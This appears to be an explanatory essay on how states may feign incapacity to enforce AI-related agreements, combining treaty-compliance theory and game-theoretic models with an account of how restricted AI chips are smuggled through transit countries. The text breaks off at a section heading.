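# Feigned incapacity and deliberate lax enforcement in international agreements on AI

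## What it means to feign incapacity

Many international agreements require a government to control people outside it, such as shippers, banks or the owners of data centres. This takes enforcement capacity, meaning the laws, staff, money, information and control of territory a state needs to make a rule effective. Some governments lack this capacity and break their agreements unintentionally. Others have enough of it but allow violations because they benefit from them, then claim to be too weak to act when a treaty partner complains. A state feigns incapacity when it claims to be unable to stop violations that it could stop without an unbearable burden. Political scientists would class this as defection, meaning a failure to do one's part of an agreement in order to gain from it. Unlike most defection, the state can deny it, and others cannot readily disprove the denial.

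An export control is a law that forbids selling or reshipping listed goods to certain places or users without a government licence. Suppose a small trading country has promised its partners to keep advanced AI chips from passing through its port to buyers barred by such a law. Servers containing the chips keep arriving labelled as ordinary computer parts. They change hands in a free-trade zone and leave for the forbidden destination. When a partner complains, the head of customs answers that the port handles six thousand containers a day with forty inspectors, and that his service cannot check every crate.

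His answer is true but of little use to the partner. No customs service opens every crate, so governments in quite different positions could give the same answer. The partner needs to know whether customs could have found these particular crates, for instance by following up a tip or asking why a three-month-old trading company needs four hundred servers.

| Situation | Could the government stop the chips at a bearable cost? | What is going on at the port |
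|---|---|---|
| Real incapacity | No | Customs has no scanners, no trained staff and no access to company records, and the treasury has no money for them |
| Manufactured incapacity | Not today, though it could have built the means | The finance ministry has struck the inspection unit from every budget since the country made its promise |
| Deliberate laxity | Yes | Officials leave the traders alone because the zone brings in rent and jobs, whether or not they offer an excuse |
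| Feigned incapacity | Yes | Officials leave the traders alone and tell partners that customs cannot cope |
| Open breach | Yes | The government announces that it will no longer stop the chips, or ships them itself without hiding it |

Only open breach is easy to recognise. In the other four situations, a foreign observer sees much the same thing: chips leave the country, customs seizes few of them, prosecutors bring no cases, and the foreign ministry sends an apologetic note. Feigned incapacity is usually deliberate laxity with a false excuse, so the two leave the same physical evidence. Manufactured incapacity is hard to recognise for a different reason, which is that the excuse is true when the government gives it. A visiting inspector would find empty desks and broken scanners, and would have to go back through several years of budgets to learn why.

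The definition also depends heavily on what counts as a "bearable cost". Almost any government could stop the chips by closing the port, but nobody would expect it to. A poor country that would have to take inspectors off food safety or drug searches has a better claim to be unable than a rich one that would lose some port fees. Honest people will disagree about the cases in between, and a good deal of feigning probably happens there, with governments exaggerating a real difficulty.

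The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance* that a bureaucracy is not monolithic and will likely contain opponents of a treaty as well as supporters. In the port country, the trade ministry may want to keep the promise while the port authority depends on the traders' fees and two customs officers take bribes to ignore violations. The ministry's plea of incapacity is then honest and the port authority's laxity deliberate, while the bribery is as much an offence against the state as a failure by it.

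Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), called genuine incapacity to keep an agreement involuntary defection, in which the people who made the promise cannot deliver it because others at home will not go along. He distinguished this from voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to renege. His main case of involuntary defection was a negotiator whose legislature refuses to ratify the deal. Applying the term to a port whose officials take bribes stretches it, and it no longer fits if the president knows what the port director is doing, could dismiss him, and leaves him in place for years. Putnam also saw that domestic constraints can help a leader in negotiations, because the other side may concede more to secure a deal the leader can get approved at home. Leaders therefore have a reason to exaggerate these constraints long before anyone accuses them of breaking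 an agreement.

### Help or punishment

The right response to the port depends on which situation the partners think they face, and treaty scholars have long disagreed about which is more common.

In the founding statement of what became known as the management school, Chayes and Chayes argue that states rarely violate treaties wilfully. They attribute most apparent violations to ambiguous treaty language, limits on what the parties are able to do, and the time that large social and economic changes take. To illustrate the limits on capacity, they contrast a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests with a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent. The ban governs only what states themselves do, and every state, however poor, can refrain from testing. The emissions promise depends on what power stations and drivers do. To keep it, as with the promise about chips, a government has to pass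 a law, write detailed regulations and build an administration that can enforce them.

Chayes and Chayes have fairly good evidence that such administrations often fall short. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of the member states had fully met the requirement to report how much of the chemicals they consumed. A group of experts found that the great majority of the states that fell short were developing countries, most of which could not comply without technical help. The treaty's secretariat and members then worked hard to close the gap, with some success, which is what one would expect if the incapacity was real. Rich states also fail to enforce their rules. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where, as Chayes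 and Chayes remark, the will and ability to control such exports were presumably at their highest. Leaky export controls are therefore weak evidence of bad faith on their own.

Given this diagnosis, Chayes and Chayes favour helping states through money, technical assistance, transition periods and continued talks. They regard economic and military sanctions as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect, and point out that states seldom use them.

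The claim that wilful breach is rare has less support than the claim that incapacity is common. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically, and they adopt the propensity to comply as a working assumption because it is useful to people who draft and run treaties. In a footnote they cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. But such a survey can count only the breaches that somebody recognised. If a government pleads weakness convincingly, observers will attribute its breach to incapacity and treat the case as further evidence that incapacity is the usual problem.

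Chayes and Chayes suggest treating ambiguity, incapacity and delay as a lawyer would, as defences that a party offers to excuse an apparent breach. If the other parties accept the defence, the conduct is strictly speaking not a violation. The defence must be made in good faith, but tribunals rarely rule on such matters, so the judgement falls to the treaty partners, who may have their own reasons not to press it. This gives a party a reason to feign incapacity, since the excuse can cancel the breach and is seldom tested in court.

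One of Chayes and Chayes's own cases shows how long a false excuse can last. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on defences against ballistic missiles allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border, and maintained for years that it was for tracking objects in space. It eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the installation. The treaty stayed in force throughout, and the American administration never seriously pursued withdrawal. An excuse about the staffing of a customs service would be harder to disprove than one about the purpose of a building that satellites could photograph. Chayes and Chayes draw the more reassuring lesson that a treaty can survive a serious violation as long as its central bargain holds,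 and they seem to have been right about this treaty.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, the standard text of the enforcement school. They accepted that states mostly comply and that punishment is rare, but argued that compliance is easy because most agreements are shallow, meaning they require little more than states would have done anyway. A deeper agreement requires a larger change in behaviour, which increases both what a state gains by cheating while others comply and the punishment needed to deter it. Good behaviour under shallow treaties is therefore little evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

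An agreement that held back AI development would be among the deepest, since governments and companies would be giving up something they badly want. If Downs and his co-authors are right, the management school's experience is least reliable for such agreements. But even if they are right, threatening a state does not help it comply if it lacks, for example, trained customs officers, and a deep agreement among many states will include some that cannot carry it out.

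The two kinds of mistake harm different parties. If the head of customs is honest and the partners impose sanctions, they cut the income of a country that already could not pay for scanners. If he is lying and they send scanners, the equipment sits in a warehouse, chips keep crossing the border, and the partners lose another year or two before they look again.

### Weakness as a tool

The treaty scholars mostly treated weakness as a misfortune. Some writers on domestic politics have described governments that put it to use.

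In *Cunning states and unaccountable international institutions* (2003), the anthropologist Shalini Randeria studies conflicts in India over the patenting of genetic resources, biodiversity, forced displacement and the privatisation of common property. She describes a "cunning state" that uses its perceived weakness to escape accountability to its own citizens. Such a state remains a central actor and adopts international economic policies selectively. A state that can choose which of these policies to adopt has more control than it admits.

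Much of the weakness in Randeria's account is a matter of perception, but Kleinfeld and Barham (2018), in *Complicit States and the Governing Strategy of Privilege Violence*, describe governments that manufacture real incapacity. They reject the usual explanation that democracies with capable bureaucracies and high levels of violence are weak states. They argue that governing factions there deliberately weaken the security services and collude with violent groups outside the state, to hold on to power and protect their own privilege and impunity. The police do become less able to act, and as citizens turn to private firms, criminals and insurgents for protection, the state's initial role becomes harder to see.

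Alisha Holland's article *Forbearance* (2016) deals with a milder practice. She defines forbearance as intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law, and studies it by comparing how districts within Latin American cities treat street vendors and squatters. Forbearance differs from incapacity because it is revocable, as when a mayor tolerates the vendors but could send the police tomorrow. It is a form of deliberate laxity, but it does not have to involve pretence. Laxity alone does not prove bad motives, since politicians often practise forbearance toward poor people for whom strict enforcement would be a disaster.

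These three accounts show that governments sometimes choose weakness or make use of it, but not how often they do so toward treaty partners. Randeria's cunning state evades its own citizens, and Holland's mayors want votes. A foreign government has intelligence services and trade data that a displaced villager lacks, but it sees less of what happens inside the ministries concerned, so a government could find it either easier or harder to feign incapacity toward a treaty partner than toward its citizens.

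### The agreements that exist so far

Most thinking about enforceable limits on AI starts from compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Compute depends on advanced chips, which are physical objects that a handful of companies design and make. A large model needs many thousands of them, housed in data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. A government can therefore count chips, license their sale and look for the data centres. It has much less control over algorithms and data, which people can easily copy and send across a border unseen. Even a government that controls the chips may not control who uses them, since a customer can rent computing power from a data centre in another country without moving any chips across a border.

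Existing chip controls come from national law and a US-led coalition, and China never agreed to them. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under licence is the H200, from the company's second tier. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

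No binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable current models). The United States and China are still at the stage of talks. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, they agreed to establish a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Just before the visit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", and that acknowledging a shared risk would be enough for a start (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

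It is unclear whether the November round took place. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still noted that the round was due that month, and no report of it seems to have appeared by early December. The two presidents did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but that they "didn't get into the definition". He also spoke against strong regulation that day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how that would work. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December,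 at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is the closest thing here to a duty that a state could fail to perform. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. A Chinese commentary on the planned agenda, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, called for the two sides to agree on which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one fails to report.

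## When pretending to be unable pays off

A government considering whether to feign incapacity has to weigh what it gains from the violations, what it receives from partners who believe its excuse, and what it loses if they stop believing it. A small model shows how these amounts trade off. Its numbers are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured them for a real state.

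### The government's choice

The port country's government gets a benefit B from letting the chips through, such as jobs and rent from the free-trade zone. Partners send aid A if they believe customs cannot cope, and impose a penalty F if they conclude that the government is cheating. They reach that conclusion with probability q. Honest enforcement has a payoff of 0, because the government gives up B and the aid stops once the problem is solved.

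A lax government always keeps B. It pays F with probability q and receives A with the remaining probability, 1 − q. Laxity therefore pays when

B + (1 − q)A − qF > 0

or, rearranged, when q is below (B + A)/(A + F). Suppose that B is 10, A is 5 and F is 30. Laxity is then worth 15 − 35q, which is above zero as long as q is below about 0.43. Without aid it is worth 10 − 30q, and the limit falls to about 0.33. A government that broke the agreement openly would face a q of 1 and lose 20, so the excuse is valuable because it lowers q.

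| Illustrative case | Laxity pays when q is below |
|---|---|
| B = 10, A = 5, F = 30 | 0.43 |
| No aid | 0.33 |
| The same aid, but partners also pay it to a government that enforces | 0.29 |
| Penalty doubled to 60 | 0.23 |
| Benefit doubled to 20 | 0.71 |

Aid encourages feigning here only because it ends when the violations end. If partners also pay the 5 to a government that enforces the rule, a lax government risks losing its aid, and the partners can deter lax enforcement with a lower chance of detection than if they offered no aid. But some states need the scanners before they can enforce anything.

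### The partners' problem

The partners see chips leaving the port and have to estimate how likely it is that the government is feigning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a warning sign should change their estimate. Suppose that of every 100 states that fail to enforce, 40 are feigning and 60 are truly incapable. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as customs ignoring a detailed tip, appears in 80% of the feigning states and 20% of the incapable ones. Then 32 feigning states and 12 incapable states show the sign, so a state that shows it has a 32/44, or about 73%, probability of feigning. For a state without the sign, the probability falls to 8/56, or about 14%.

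If the partners punish every state that shows the sign, they punish 12 of the 60 states that really are incapable, or one in five. An incapable state then has a 0.8 chance of receiving aid worth 5 and a 0.2 chance of a penalty of 30, for an expected payoff of −2. It would do better not to join the agreement unless the trade through its port makes up for that loss.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 40%. If only 10 states in 100 were feigning, the same sign would appear in 8 feigners and 18 incapable states, so the probability that a state showing it was feigning would be 31%. Two partners can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about punishment, because only one of them shares the management school's view that wilful breach is rare.

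The starting figure depends on what the partners do. If they punish every state with the sign, a feigner faces a q of 0.8 and expects to lose 13, so governments stop feigning. Most of the states that still show the sign are then honest, the partners become reluctant to punish, and feigning becomes worthwhile again. Suppose the partners are willing to punish only when a state with the sign is at least as likely to be feigning as not. The two sides then settle at the point where 20% of non-enforcing states are feigning, because out of every 100 such states, 16 feigners and 16 incapable states show the sign. The partners punish about 54% of the states that show it, which gives feigners a q of 0.43 and leaves them indifferent between cheating and enforcing. In this mixed-strategy equilibrium, feigning becomes less common but does not disappear, and the partners still punish some honest states.

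### Aid that lasts as long as the problem

The closest published models come from research on terrorism, where a government can say it is unable to control an armed group on its territory. *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (Bapat, 2011) models American military aid to such governments. The aid lasts only as long as the terrorist campaign, so the host government has little incentive to defeat the group. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that protection against a problem weakens the incentive to prevent it.

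In this model, the United States keeps paying even though its aid does not disarm the group, because the aid discourages the host from negotiating a settlement with the terrorists and so preserves a status quo that the United States prefers. Partners may likewise have other reasons to keep funding a customs service that never improves, such as a military base in the country.

Using data for 1997 to 2006, Bapat found that American military aid lengthened the survival of terrorist groups in recipient countries by 59%. Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard*, retested this with year-by-year data and added Britain, France and Germany as donors. They estimated that aid lengthened survival by 30% to 128%, depending on the donor and the method of comparison. Aid from other countries weakened the effect, perhaps because a host with several donors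 has less to fear from losing one.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since donors may send more money where groups are hardest to destroy. Bapat tried to correct for this using the host country's population and regime type, but Kim and colleagues objected that both affect how long groups survive. They used the donor's total government spending instead and still found the effect. The evidence that this kind of aid prolongs the problem is therefore fairly good. The evidence that host governments prolong it deliberately is weaker, because a group may also outlast the aid when an honest government spends the money badly.

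### The states that are hardest to read

If partners help governments that are unable to comply and punish those that are unwilling, an unwilling government has a reason to pretend it is unable. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues, 2016) models this problem. In the model, a government suffers attacks by a terrorist group based in another state. That state may be a sponsor, which supports the group, or a host, which would like to stop it. Sanctions reduce what a sponsor can give the group, but they also reduce what a host can spend on police, so the group benefits if the government sanctions a host or fails to sanction a sponsor.

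The government cannot see the other state's intentions but can see roughly how capable it is. Bapat and colleagues measure capacity by a number b between 1 and 2. If the group alone would succeed with probability p, a sponsor raises this to bp, and a willing host lowers it to p/b. Sponsorship costs the sponsor k, and φ is the value of trade between the two countries.

When b is below k/p, a sponsor could add so little to the group's chances that sponsorship would not be worthwhile. The government concludes that any attacks come from a group acting alone, and imposes no sanctions. When b is above p/φ, a host willing to stop the group would be strong enough to make attacks pointless, so any attacks show that the state is a sponsor. The government still imposes no sanctions, because it would lose too much trade. Between these limits, it cannot tell sponsors from willing hosts, and it imposes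 sanctions some of the time. With the values Bapat and colleagues use in their main illustration, this range runs from about 1.17 to 1.67.

They tested the prediction on American sanctions between 1970 and 2005 against 85 states where terrorists had attacked American interests. The probability of sanctions first rose and then fell as the state's capacity increased, which matches the model's prediction, while the number of attacks had no detectable effect. The test is indirect, though, because it counts sanctions imposed for other stated reasons, such as those on Syria in the 1990s over drug trafficking. It also leaves out NATO allies and the major powers, so it gives little information about the most capable states.

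Bapat and colleagues' main example of a state in the uncertain range is Pakistan. After the attacks of September 2001, its leader, Pervez Musharraf, promised to help the United States against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and received billions of dollars in aid. Thousands of Pakistani soldiers died fighting the Taliban, and Musharraf survived several assassination attempts, which suggests real effort. But Pakistani officials reportedly warned al-Qaeda of coming drone strikes, and Osama bin Laden was found living less than a mile from a leading military academy. Bapat and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know whether Pakistan's governments were hosts or sponsors. The United States put far more money and intelligence work into that question than treaty partners would usually put into investigating a customs service.

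If the model carries over to chips, a plea of incapacity is most useful to a middle-income trading state whose customs service is able to do the job but has few enough resources to make the excuse plausible. A rich trading centre would have more trouble persuading anyone, but it might not need to. If its partners depend on it so much that they would impose a penalty of only 8, the illustrative government with a benefit of 10 comes out ahead even if they are certain to conclude that it cheated.

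### Punishing a government that may be innocent

Partners who cannot tell neglect from bad luck might punish bad results anyway. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared (2012) analyze when this makes sense. In their model, a ruler relies on a local authority to prevent riots, terrorism or crime, but cannot see how hard the authority tries. Large disturbances sometimes occur even when the authority makes a full effort. The ruler can step in and suppress disturbances by force, but this harms both sides.

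The best arrangement they find uses a threshold. While disturbances stay below it, the ruler leaves the authority alone. After a larger one the ruler intervenes for a time, more harshly than the disturbance itself requires, and then returns to cooperation. The authority makes an effort if

(fall in the chance of punishment due to effort) × (loss from being punished) ≥ cost of effort,

with the loss discounted because it lies in the future. To illustrate, suppose that effort costs 10 and lowers the chance of a large disturbance from 50% to 10%. Ignoring the discount, punishment must then cost the authority at least 25. The authority makes the effort, and the ruler still punishes it one time in ten.

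In this equilibrium the ruler can work out that the authority did its best, and punishes it anyway. If he spared it on those grounds, it would have no reason to try. Punishment also hurts the ruler, but Padró i Miquel and Yared argue that his threat is credible because the authority will stop making an effort if he doesn't carry it out. Interventions are therefore temporary and recurring, and harsher ones have to be shorter. Both sides would do better if the ruler could commit to permanent punishment, since so severe a threat would rarely have to be carried out.

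The ruler can also pay the authority for keeping disturbances small. The relationship can then settle into regular payments without interventions, or repeated interventions without payments, depending partly on what happened in the early years. The authority receives these payments after it succeeds, whereas in Bapat's 2011 model the aid ends when the recipient succeeds.

Padró i Miquel and Yared find the pattern in early imperial Rome, the Chechen wars and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The three cases show that rulers behave this way, but they are too few and too loosely matched to the model to test it.

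Two assumptions limit what treaty partners can learn from this. The first is that the local authority can always do the job, so punishing it for bad luck at least induces effort in future. Punishing a truly incapable state would not have that effect, which is also the problem with penalties that ignore intent. The second is that the ruler can take over the task himself, whereas foreign governments can rarely take over another country's customs service.

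### When better evidence weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that some kinds of better evidence make cheating more common. The paper is about cyberattacks, where a victim may not know who attacked, or whether anyone did. The victim gains y by retaliating against the right party and loses 1 − y by retaliating against the wrong one, so she retaliates only if she thinks the probability that a suspect is guilty is above 1 − y. If y is one quarter, she must be more than 75% sure.

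One of their numerical examples fits the port fairly well if an honest failure replaces a false alarm. There is a single suspect, and the victim will retaliate if she is at least half sure that the suspect attacked. A suspicious signal appears after 75% of attacks, and 25% of the time when there has been no attack. In equilibrium the suspect attacks a quarter of the time. Investigators then discover a piece of code that only this attacker uses, which they find in 25% of attacks. When they find it, the victim is certain the suspect attacked. But the ordinary signal, without the code, now follows only 50% of attacks, so it is weaker evidence. If the suspect kept attacking at the old rate, the victim's belief after an ordinary signal would drop from 50% to 40%, and she would not retaliate. Knowing this, the suspect attacks more often, a third of the time instead of a quarter.

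Partners could make the same mistake when judging enforcement at a port. If they came to expect written proof that a minister had ordered the port to ignore the traders, a government that was careful to write nothing down would look more innocent than before.

When there are several suspects and one becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. American officials say that Russian military intelligence took advantage of North Korea's reputation by routing its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In another invented example, Baliga and colleagues suppose that a victim who used to miss a third of one rival's attacks now detects them all, but mistakes the newly detected ones for a second rival's. She is then never 75% sure who attacked, so she stops retaliating, and both rivals attack whenever they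 can. Similarly, when chips may have passed through any of several transit countries and one of those countries is notorious for leaks, its neighbours run less risk of being blamed.

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in this model, because each remaining alarm is stronger evidence of feigning. Even an unsympathetic enforcer therefore has a reason to help honest states. In the earlier illustration, if training enabled half of the 60 incapable states to enforce the rule, 32 feigners and 6 incapable states would show a warning sign, and the probability that a state showing one was feigning would rise from 73% to 84%.

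Deterrence also improves if the victim can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. According to Baliga and colleagues, the best policy may be milder after the most ambiguous signals, and it concentrates on the suspects most likely to change their behaviour, who are not necessarily the most aggressive.

### Tolerating some breaches

In the models so far, every wilful breach is something to deter. Downs and Rocke (1995), who belong to the enforcement school, question this in *Optimal Imperfection?*, a book on how uncertainty about domestic politics shapes international institutions. A government that signs a trade agreement does not know how strongly industries at home will demand protection in later years. If the penalty were high enough to deter every breach, the government might refuse to sign, or sign and then see the agreement collapse in a crisis. The parties may do better with moderate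 penalties, which prevent routine cheating but let a government under exceptional pressure break the rule and accept the penalty.

In the port model, exceptional pressure means a large B. If a recession raised B from 10 to 40, the government would gain from laxity even if it were certain to incur the penalty of 30. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* (2001) applies similar reasoning to escape clauses, which let a government openly suspend a commitment, and finds that this flexibility makes agreements easier to reach.

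An escape clause also gives a government an alternative to feigning incapacity. Suppose the agreement lets it suspend its duty for a price of 20, and that partners catch 80% of feigners. In the recession, suspension is worth 40 − 20 = 20 and feigning is worth 45 − 28 = 17, so the government does better by suspending openly. In a normal year, suspension would leave it 10 worse off, and it enforces the rule. If partners caught fewer than about 71% of feigners, it would feign in the recession instead.

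This argument applies better to tariffs than to chips. A government can lower a tariff again after a bad year, which largely stops the damage, but chips that crossed a border during a one-year suspension keep working for years.

### What the models leave out

These models mostly treat a government as one actor that adds up its gains and losses, but the port authority profits from the traders while exporters throughout the country would pay for the sanctions. Suppose the port authority and its political backers take the whole benefit of 10 and bear a tenth of the penalty of 30. They gain 7 even if the partners are certain to act, so raising q cannot deter them. A smaller penalty that falls on the port authority might work better, but the partners would need to know who inside the government is protecting the trade. That may be as hard for an outsider to learn as whether the government is feigning.

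Bapat and colleagues likewise have to class Pakistan as either a sponsor or a host, though its army could have been fighting the Taliban while its intelligence service sheltered some of them.

Reputation is the other large omission. Bapat and colleagues model a single round, and Baliga and colleagues set reputation aside to study attribution. Padró i Miquel and Yared let past behaviour matter, but only between one ruler and one authority over one task. Governments deal with the same partners over trade, drugs, migration and defence. If a state lied about drug shipments, its partners will be more suspicious when its customs service loses track of chips, even if the second failure is honest. A state with a good reputation has more to lose from exposure than the agreement's penalty, which raises F. Partners who need an ally's help elsewhere may prefer not to reach a judgement at all, which lowers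 q.

In the port model, making the excuse also does the government no harm, but in practice it might. When a government tells its treaty partners that it cannot control its own port, investors and lenders hear it too.

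## How restricted AI chips pass through transit countries

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese buyers have continued to get the chips, largely by transshipment, which here means sending goods through an intermediate country to hide their destination. Investigators have traced shipments through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and India.

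The trade looks much like what happens at the invented port in the earlier sections, including the servers labelled as ordinary computer parts. But none of these countries promised to uphold the American rules, so a customs service that misses a pallet of chips has not broken an agreement. The trade is still useful evidence of how much a transit country can do about smuggling and how much outsiders can learn about its efforts.

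### From order to resale

AI chips usually travel inside servers, which companies such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro build around chips designed by Nvidia. A barred buyer needs somebody else to place the order. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that two men created a fake property company in Tampa as a front. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors told the court that the scheme sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. The seller was best placed to stop this, by asking why a property company needed 400 AI chips and visiting the building where it planned to run them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, could require such visits for large orders.

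Suppliers ask who will use the equipment, and smugglers lie to them. In October 2024, Hao Global paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards, each able to connect up to eight Nvidia H100 chips. The Wire China reports that Hao Global told Lenovo's compliance team the chips were for a user in the United States, when the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so the lie removed the main check. American officials could still have stopped the boards in New York, but only by comparing the courier's export papers with what Hao Global had told Lenovo.

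Import into the transit country is often legal. Until November 2026 a Malaysian company could generally buy the chips without an American licence, and Malaysian customs had little reason to hold them. Officials could have learned more by checking whether the importer could use what it bought. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, quotes American prosecutors as saying that the front company in one case had no capacity to store or use the quantities it ordered. A government could discover this without inspecting the shipments. A server with eight recent Nvidia chips draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts at full load, so ten thousand chips need some 13 to 18 megawatts before cooling, and the electricity supplier knows whether the importer has a connection of that size. An official would have to compare the import and electricity records, and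 would need legal authority to see both.

Suppliers and American officials sometimes visit a buyer to check that the servers are still there. In the Supermicro case, the largest so far, prosecutors allege that the people involved set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. An inspector can expose a dummy by switching it on and reading the serial numbers from the chips instead of the labels. A buyer who shows real servers and moves them afterwards is harder to catch. Epoch AI mentions a broker whose $120 million order was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, and still lists his 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted. To catch such a buyer, inspectors would have to come back unannounced, which American officials can do abroad only if the host state lets them.

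When the servers leave the transit country, its customs service is the only authority that can physically stop them. To do so, it needs a law that makes the shipment illegal and a way to identify the right pallet, such as a tip or a list of suspected traders.

Sellers in China barely hide the trade, since reselling the chips is legal there. American newspapers found more than 70 distributors in one 2024 investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that the armed forces had used their official channels to publish notices naming restricted Nvidia products. The Chinese government has little reason to enforce American rules, though it could probably close this market. In 2025 it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip, after Washington had lifted its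 own ban on selling it.

### Estimates from trade records

Comparing two countries' records of the same trade, which economists call mirror data, can reveal hidden trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap, because a trader who has to disguise servers in Malaysia can declare them honestly in China, where customs officials aren't looking for goods restricted by the US.

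Mirror data also differ for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, whereas exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. Many countries' export statistics exclude goods that only pass through a free-trade zone. It is also impossible to tell from the totals which servers contained restricted chips. Still, one country's figure is more than six times the other's, a gap far too large for freight costs or late paperwork to explain. Malaysia's own statisticians could have found this gap with a few days' work once both sets of figures were published.

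C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that works from public records, looked for individual shipments instead. It identified 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. The method finds only shipments whose papers mention the chips, so it misses mislabelled ones. The findings are therefore good evidence that the routes exist, but they give almost no indication of how much passes through them.

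### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI has made the most careful attempt at a total. It counts in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one H100 chip, and estimates the total smuggled through 2025 in two ways. The first starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say have left legal trade:

total = (alleged chips × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

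The estimated total of smuggled chips depends most on the detection rate. If 100,000 chips from the known cases arrived, the total is 1 million at a detection rate of 10%, 400,000 at 25% and 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate is about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

The second estimate starts from the market in China:

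total = (number of sellers × chips each one sells) ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers

Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers operated in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves.

The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Combined, they give a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is roughly a third of all AI computing power in China. These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

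The two methods agree fairly well, though some chips appear in both. Averaging them makes the final range narrower than either method alone would justify. Earlier estimates are also close. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the think tank's model of the Chinese market. If the number of sellers in that model is badly wrong, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

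The allegations behind the first method add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that. The table lists those two cases and three smaller ones, using Epoch AI's figures.

| Case | Allegation | H100-equivalents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent them on to China | about 141,000 | US indictment |
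| Megaspeed | Some 50,000 imported chips are missing from the company's data centres | about 111,000 | US criminal investigation |
| Aperia | Company officers lied to suppliers about who would use the servers | about 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | The company invented an American end user | 1,776 | Figure from a plea deal |
| Tampa property company | A front company shipped chips through Thailand and Malaysia | 126 | US prosecution |

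### Supermicro and Megaspeed

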